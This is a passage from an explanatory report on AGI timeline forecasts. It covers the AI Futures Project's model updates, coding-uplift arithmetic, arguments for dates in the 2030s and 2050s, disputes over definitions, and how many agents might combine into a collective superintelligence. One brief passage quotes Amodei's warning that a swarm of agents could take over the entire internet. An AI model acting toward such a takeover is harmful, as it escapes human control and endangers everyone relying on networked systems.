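Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, agreed with some of it and changed the model. He and his colleagues defended the upward bend by arguing that horizons had seemed to double about every four months in 2024 and 2025, faster than the longer trend, that this growth might speed up further, and that AI would help with research before it reached the threshold. These are decent reasons to expect some bend, but they don't establish how sharp it should be, and the predicted date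 depends heavily on that.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the group's rebuilt model that December, also defends using a model to forecast at all. It argues that forecasters have to weigh many considerations anyway, and that a model lets others see how they did it. titotal's critique is a good example of this benefit, since nobody could have found those problems in a forecast based on a hunch.

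The rebuilt model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and the group attributed the shift to improvements in the modelling. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed growth curve. When one reader set time horizons to grow exponentially with effective compute, the Automated Coder didn't arrive until 2042. titotal had only glanced at the new version, but pointed out that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year while the predicted superexponential growth hadn't appeared.

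### From time horizons to uplift

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend and that new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on it. Both men had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close.

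Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. If time horizons grow at a constant exponential rate, dividing the threshold by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is roughly six months. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from lowering the threshold.

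In August the group conceded that this way of setting the threshold had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people who disagree about how the curve bends get vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same criticism a year earlier. The group added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

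An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so the calculation follows the amount above 1. If uplift is U₀ today, the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U\*, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, the waiting time is

t = d × log₂ [(U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)] months.

As a purely illustrative example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the threshold is 17 times, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 16, which is a factor of 32, or five doublings. The threshold is 20 months away if each doubling takes four months, and 40 months away if each takes eight.

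Kokotajlo's own median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies in its median case, adds less than four months. The method's great advantage over time horizons is that a large error in the threshold changes the date only slightly. A doubling time of ten months, however, would move the date to early 2030.

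The starting uplift is also uncertain. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave estimates averaging 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, raising the starting uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast from spring 2030 to September 2027.

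The estimate of the doubling time came largely from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later model was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate in the same proportion, but if they exaggerate more with each new model, the estimate is too short. The two uplift figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that growth had been slower.

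The other new method extrapolated revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would be earning and extended the revenue trend to that level. They assumed revenue growth would soon slow, since revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as how much computing a company sets aside for customers.

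All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. It should count for less than agreement between three separate measurements, because the same few people chose all the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

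Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

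The three forecasters differ mainly in how far they trust the model. Kokotajlo moved its output only one month earlier, because real events were progressing at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, which pointed to mid-2027. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland added time for possible shortages of training data and for unknown flaws. He allowed for unknown flaws because he had done so in 2025, and by August 2026 his later date looked better than the old model's.

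### The November update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again, by much more. METR had spent months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, a finding that others dispute. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on SAR before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would likely arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. All these forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much.

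A surprise that large suggests a fault in the model. The authors went through several possible explanations and reached no firm conclusion, so they set the model beside a handful of simpler methods:

| Method | What it does | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI's taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
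| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growth in how much each point on the Epoch index adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes a software-only singularity, with superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

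Two rows have two dates each. For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per index point, the date is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no real help a year ago, so that the whole speed-up has come since.

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates should be too late if the authors are right about how AI research works. The labour method's date could be too early, because it relies on staff's reports about themselves.

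The last row gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. The authors ran the old model many times with different inputs, kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and took the date from those. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste had already matched the median human researcher's by September. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Under Kokotajlo's settings, this procedure keeps fewer than one simulation in 25, and the authors already suspect that the model is wrong somewhere. If the speed-up has a cause that the model doesn't represent, the remaining simulations are a poor guide to what happens next.

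Most of these methods also use evidence from one company, Anthropic. If its speed-up is smaller or more temporary than it looks, several of the dates will move later together. But the methods do show that reaching human-level AI in 2027 doesn't require the kind of exotic curve that titotal criticized. Extending the recent pace in a straight line is enough, provided the pace is real and lasts another year.

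Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with the direction of the update but thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and said that if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He also complained that anyone shocked by the METR report should have updated earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months.

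The step from SAR to TED-AI is easier to dispute. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people with long timelines usually doubt that superhuman AI researchers would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because someone must still collect data on all the other kinds of work. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds. This objection doesn't affect the SAR forecast, but it weakens the 35 to 65% forecast for TED-AI, which depends on the model's assumption that the second step is a continuation of the first.

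Kokotajlo sounded a little more cautious by the end of the month. He told Erdil that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, but might take until 2028 or 2029.

### Christiano, Patel and Amodei

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He led alignment work at OpenAI while it was developing the method of training models on human feedback. In an interview published in November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That is a harder threshold than TED-AI, which only has to match or beat the top experts, so his estimate is closer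 to the AI Futures Project's range than it first looks.

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He still thinks so, but he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, "plausibly as early as next year".

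Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians, he says, want to understand their subject, so a list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented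 it two years sooner, because some of the main ideas were already known. Patel expects persistent AI with a wide knowledge of the literature to find many more such combinations of existing ideas.

Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company, had predicted "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027. His later warnings are about narrower abilities. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". This warning is about what a team of agents could do in computer security, and it could come true while AI was still mediocre at other work, such as accounting.

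Amodei also called in his essay for companies to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants the same and, ideally, an industry-wide pause.

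## The case for the 2030s, for mid-century, and against any single date

The forecasts for 2027 to 2029 depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research within the next year or two. Many forecasters doubt that it will, or doubt that faster AI research would soon produce AI able to do everyone else's work. Those who predict the 2030s mostly point to the supply of money, power and chips, or to an ability that nobody yet knows how to build.

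### Limits on inputs around 2030

Benjamin Todd set out the argument about supply in March 2025. AI improves because companies keep multiplying the computing power and research effort behind it, and he thought they could continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032. He expected a training run in 2028 to cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of profits. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and the one after that would take trillions. If AI chips kept selling at the early 2025 rate, they would use more than 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need over 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the leading AI chips, could perhaps make five times as many as it did then, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Companies also can't keep multiplying their research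 staff.

A made-up example shows how slower growth turns into a later date. Suppose human-level AI needs 100,000 times the effective compute of late 2026. At tenfold growth a year, that takes five years and ends in late 2031. Now suppose tenfold growth lasts only three years, after which spending stays flat and only better chips (1.5 times a year) and better algorithms (3 times) contribute. The first three years supply a factor of 1,000, and the remaining factor of 100 takes

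ln 100 / ln (1.5 × 3) ≈ 3.1 years,

which moves the date to early 2033. If algorithms also slow to 1.5 times a year, the last stretch takes 5.7 years and the date is autumn 2035.

Todd gave roughly even odds to AI with transformative effects by around 2030 and to a slowdown without it, though he said his figure ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day. He thought the chance of such AI arriving in any one year would be highest while inputs grew fastest and would fall once growth slowed, and he did not conclude that it would arrive in the 2030s. Limits on that growth explain how it could fail to arrive by 2030, but they leave the date open for decades. A forecaster who settles on 2034 must also believe that AI will be close to having transformative effects when growth slows.

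Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back on that analysis in October and found that all the sources of progress he had listed were still working and that he had underestimated the pace. Money also looks less scarce now. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, so the industry can pay for more of its growth from sales.

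Power is a harder limit to overcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or only 17% a year. Computing for AI can grow faster than that, because new chips do more work per watt and AI can take a larger share of each data centre. But that share can't exceed 100%, and better chips alone won't sustain the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs.

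Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that today's methods may equally well reach their natural limits by then. They think training models on what they do in simulations and the real world may overcome a shortage of good training data. They estimate that AGI, which by their definition requires only the ability of the median person, will arrive "perhaps within the next decade or less".

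The argument from inputs is weakest on researchers. If agents can do AI research, companies no longer need to keep finding more people, and one limit on progress disappears. Chips and electricity would still be limited, so the 2030s remain plausible if progress depends mainly on computing power for experiments.

### One or two missing abilities

More computing power may also not be enough. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), which draws on eight interviews with AI leaders and thinkers in January 2026, lists four things that current systems lack: continual learning (keeping what one learns on the job), long-term planning, a model of how the world works, and robustness. The interviewees disagreed about whether larger versions of today's systems would have them.

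A company can't schedule the arrival of an ability that needs a new idea. If researchers have a 15% chance of finding the idea each year, they have a 50% chance of finding it within 4.3 years, which is by spring 2031 counting from the end of 2026. If AI needs two such ideas and researchers look for both at once, a 50% chance of finding both takes 7.6 years, until mid-2034. The 15% is only an illustration, and these dates are very sensitive to it. Todd counted a major new source of progress every year or two, the latest at the time being the training of models to reason. That rate would suggest a shorter wait if any of the new methods happened to supply what was missing.

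Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used to be prominent among those forecasting AGI in the 2030s. Lockwood's list of company leaders' predictions includes his expectation that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. His forecast has since moved earlier, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) ("From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years'") follows his statements through 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, with a margin of no more than a year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

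Hassabis moved to the earlier date without declaring the problems solved. Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), and Hassabis called the remaining work hard but not impossible. 澎湃新闻 links his confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which reported in February that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to other molecules in the hardest cases. That result is impressive, but a specialised system is poor evidence about continual learning or long-range planning. Hassabis is well placed to see progress on the missing abilities, so his change of date is a good reason to doubt that they will take many years, though it isn't an independent measurement of that progress.

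### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Without Hassabis, the clearest forecast for the 2030s comes from Metaculus users. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the site, had a median forecast of October 2027 at the end of October 2025. A companion question about the first "general" AI system had a median of June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By mid-March 2026, that median had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. All of these forecasts predate the results of autumn 2026.

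*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires "general" AI to be a single unified software system that can do everything on a list. One item is reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and can exchange text, images and audio with the candidate. Sarma and colleagues add that the conditions include a robotics threshold. An AI that did all the world's office work but could not control a robot well enough would fail. A loose team of separate agents might also fail, however capable, because the system has to be unified.

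In answer to a third question on the site, forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Counting from October 2027, that puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the date for general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough date, and only 332 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,800 for the question on general AI. Still, the mismatch suggests that much of the delay until 2033 comes from the list of conditions, including robotics, rather than from doubts about how intelligent AI will be.

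### The panel that expects 2050

The best-documented forecast for mid-century comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its three groups: experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists; superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions; and a group representing the general public.

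Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% in both groups. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

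The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the forecast is later without that assumption. Multiplying by 80%, the median expert's probability that it does, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The event being forecast is also a vote, which could come years after the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question that asked panellists what share of a future panel would judge progress to have been "rapid". The institute's report had wrongly treated an expected share of 30% as a 30% chance of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists estimate the probability of a majority. Anyone who expects colleagues to be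 slow to admit that AGI has arrived should still give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

There are good reasons for a late date under this definition. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI, and the money could also run out. In their comments on the late 2025 survey, some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected agents to bring in far more revenue. If there is a bubble and it bursts, spending could fall well before power or chips become the limit.

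Forecasters can also reach a late date by listing everything that has to go right: the algorithms, the chips, the power, the money, and the absence of war or a strict ban. If there are eight such conditions and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all eight hold is only 17% (0.8⁸). The result depends heavily on the individual figures, and at 95% each it rises to 66%. It's also easy to set the figures too low, because the conditions are linked. AI that clearly works attracts money, which pays for power stations and chip factories.

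Most panellists who name mid-century still think AI will be important before then. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 from the panel's other answers. The comparison is loose because the 35% is an average and the other figures are medians, but many experts apparently expect AI to transform society before it meets the definition of AGI.

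The survey took place before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the panel had already underestimated the speed of progress on several near-term questions. Todd reports that in a different survey, from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which carries one of those prizes, in November 2026. A mid-century forecast is therefore less credible if it rests on a general sense that hard intellectual work is decades away, though people who misjudge mathematics may still be right about ordinary jobs.

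The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's next survey, which was about risks. The one after that was to cover benefits. If the institute repeated the AGI question now, the dates would probably be earlier, but perhaps not by much. When it repeated the question about AI's importance after nine months, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer.

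### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the search for a date is a mistake. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, in which organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

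Genewein and colleagues mention this view as an alternative to their own scenarios. As they summarize it, AI would have profound effects, but these would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. There would then be no single year that separated the world before AGI from the world after it.

The economy of 2026 mostly fits the normal-technology view. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026. Even Dario Amodei, whose dates are among the earliest, said this year that powerful AI might take one to five years to spread through white-collar jobs, according to Lockwood's list. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also consistent with this view, because proving a theorem doesn't require hospitals or banks to reorganise.

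This argument is harder to apply to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without persuading a customer or a regulator. If that makes research much faster, AI could become far more capable than people while the rest of the economy is still adopting the models of 2026. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to argue that AI research also depends on slow contact with the outside world, because models can't learn to do most jobs well until people use them in those jobs. This is plausible for nursing or management, but much less so for writing code, where a computer can check the result in seconds.

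Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives a different reason to avoid precise dates. Forecasters have predicted AI's technical progress well by extending straight lines on graphs, but politics, the economy and culture increasingly affect what happens, and that method doesn't work for them. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A government that restricts training, or a war that stops chip exports from Taiwan, could delay AGI by years.

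Dates are still useful. A company deciding whether to build a power station for 2032 has to estimate how likely AI is to need the electricity. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as a set of scenarios to prepare for, including ones with early dates, and deciding in advance which events should prompt a rethink, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

### LeCun and the limits of text

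Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of the idea that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that AI should learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. The systems he prefers are also neural networks, so if he is right, neural AI can still reach human level, but the companies scaling up language models are spending most of their money on the wrong design.

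*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar case about video. Models can't learn from video the way they learn from text, despite years of research and ample computing power and data, so making them larger won't solve the problem. The essay accepts that someone will eventually solve it, but also assumes that AGI must be able to see. If AGI is defined by office work alone, poor vision matters only for tasks that require sight, such as finding a button on a screen or checking a drawing.

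LeCun's record is a reason to be cautious about claims that text can't teach something. In 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that it moves when somebody pushes the table, but he thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. One correct answer doesn't prove that a model understands physics, but his prediction that models would never learn this fact was wrong.

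The proofs of 2026 don't refute his main argument, because doing mathematics doesn't require knowing how objects move. They do count against the stronger claim that systems based on language models can't reason their way to anything new. He also disagrees with the AI companies more about methods than dates. In 2025 he said of human-level AI, "It may not be decades. It's several years."

### Which disagreements are about definitions

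Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from wording, because the forecasts below are for quite different events. At the early extreme, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI would reach AGI by his own standard, at least inside the company, by the end of that year, as Lockwood records.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
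| Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI has an internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | One system has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2026 | AI matches the median person at most cognitive tasks | Perhaps within a decade |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | One unified system passes a list of tests, including robotics | September 2032 |
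| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a product on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Even reports of the same interview can differ on how Hassabis defines AGI. 澎湃新闻 reports that he requires all human cognitive abilities, while Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system with no lasting memory might meet the second definition but not the first.

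Reviewers also confuse what the technology can do with how fast people adopt it, two things Narayanan and Kapoor want to distinguish. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation of labour in the survey of AI researchers as requiring economic deployment, although the survey asked only what machines could do.

Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo's TED-AI must match the top experts, which is more than the panel requires, yet in April 2026 his median for it was about 2029. The panel, surveyed within weeks, said 2050. Its extra conditions on price and agreement might account for some of the 21-year gap. If the first AI with the right abilities cost a hundred times the panel's limit, and costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would meet the limit in 3.3 years. Even if the panel took another five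 years to be convinced, more than twelve years of the gap would remain.

Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to disputes over whether current methods are enough, how quickly AI will spread, and how fast it will improve once it can help with its own development. The last dispute probably matters most for the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to produce AI that can quickly learn any job. Someone who thinks each occupation will require its own data and years of trial and error can accept that AI research will be automated in 2028 and still give a date near 2050.

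## How many agents might combine into a super-agent

People who agree on when one AI will match a person can still disagree about what ten thousand of them could do together. The idea of a combined intelligence predates today's language models. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote that a system could far outdo the human mind by thinking faster, thinking better, or consisting of a great many smaller minds. He called the last collective superintelligence. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more commercial version called Comprehensive AI Services. According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), Drexler expected superintelligent abilities to come from many specialised services working together rather than from one all-purpose agent.

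Later proposals differ over who belongs to the team, but they rely on the same few mechanisms.

### How agents combine

Copying is the simplest way to build a large group of agents. A company can train one copy of a model as a specialist, start thousands more when there is work for them, and stop them when there isn't. Genewein and colleagues compare this with research on computer chips, where keeping up the historical rate of progress now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. A company with artificial researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

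Copies can also think faster than people do. This helps most with work that must be done in sequence, which extra workers can't speed up. At 50 times human speed, ten years of thinking takes about ten weeks. But the rest of the world doesn't speed up. During a month-long laboratory trial, such a copy would have time for four years of thought, most of it probably wasted.

Agents can share what they learn by writing notes, as people do, but copies of one model could also combine what they learn directly, because they all use the same long list of numbers. When a company trains a model on many chips, each chip uses its own examples to calculate how the numbers should change, and the system averages the changes and applies them everywhere. Agents at work could in principle do the same. Each could learn a different job during the day, and all of them could do every job the next morning. A discussion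 of the LessWrong essay *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* treats this as an advantage no human organisation can match. But changes that help separately can interfere when combined, and Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of what one agent saw and did may not be enough to teach another to make good decisions.

Dividing labour lets a team do what none of its members can. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of agents producing a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator writes the report. Genewein and colleagues caution that the specialists in today's teams are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

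A team can also make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance of solving it at least once. But somebody must be able to recognise the right answer, and the attempts have to differ. If half the problems are completely beyond the model, a million attempts will still leave that half unsolved.

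Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that a team should contain agents that think differently. Their example is the history of stomach ulcers. Early studies pointed to excess acid as the cause, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation, but a few kept working on it and eventually showed it was right. If all the researchers had thought alike, they might have abandoned it altogether. Singer and Garzino Demo also think one investigator can rarely be both very careful and very adventurous, so a good team has some of each.

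Agents gain most from checking one another's work on long jobs. The agent described earlier, which gets 95% of its steps right, finishes only about 60% of ten-step jobs without a mistake. If a second agent catches and corrects four fifths of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spots and can't see half of the errors, it catches four fifths of the other half, or two fifths of the total. The error rate then falls only to 3% and the job succeeds 74% of the time, which is less than half the improvement.

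Finally, someone or something has to decide who does what. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can follow only a few others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove most of the layers. In a very large team, the chief executive would still be limited by how fast it could write, though not by how fast it could read, since today's models can take in several books in seconds. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, and at that rate a manager would need 33 hours to write 200 words to each of 300,000 agents. The manager could copy itself, but then the copies would have to agree with one another.

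Prices avoid this problem because nobody needs to understand the whole system. Agents offer their services, buyers choose among them, and cheap specialists get the work that doesn't justify an expensive general model. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to create demand for a wide variety of agents and for software that sends each task to a suitable one.

These mechanisms partly work against each other. Identical copies are the easiest to coordinate and the best at sharing what they learn, but they are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Sharing everything at once also makes agents more alike. Singer and Garzino Demo cite models of research communities in which tightly connected groups settle too early on whatever looked promising first. A company of copies might have to keep some teams from learning what others had found.

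### The arithmetic of copies

If running costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a yearly budget that buys N₀ copies today will buy

N(t) = N₀ × 4ᵗ

copies after t years. Take a firm that spends $10 million a year to run 100 copies around the clock. These prices are only an illustration. After three years the same $10 million pays for 6,400 copies, and after six years for 409,600. The yearly cost of one copy has gone from $100,000 to about $1,560 and then to about $24. Strictly speaking, the later copies needn't be of the same model. They are copies of whatever can then do the same work most cheaply.

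A fourfold yearly fall in cost is a cautious estimate. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from price competition, which can't continue forever. Budgets are also growing. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Assumption | Copies after three years, per copy today | Copies after six years, per copy today |
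|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 4 times a year, budget fixed | 64 | 4,096 |
| Cost falls 9 times a year, budget fixed | 729 | 531,441 |
| Cost falls 4 times a year, budget grows 4 times a year | 4,096 | 16.8 million |

The last row can't hold for six years. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and six more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces. Three years would take it to $2.6 trillion, which is very hard to imagine but not impossible.

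Companies also won't devote all their computing power to running agents. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company OpenBrain uses only 6% of its computing power to run its automated coders and 25% for their experiments. The best models may also need more computing power to run. If each year's leading model needed four times as much as the last, a fixed budget would run the same number of copies of the leading model every year, although older models would keep getting cheaper to run.

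The arithmetic's largest omission is the quality of the agents' thinking. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that people differ from dogs in intelligence rather than speed. Four thousand dogs thinking at 50 times the normal speed still couldn't do algebra. The arithmetic shows how much labour of today's quality will be available, but no amount of it will be enough for some problems.

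### A company of human-level agents

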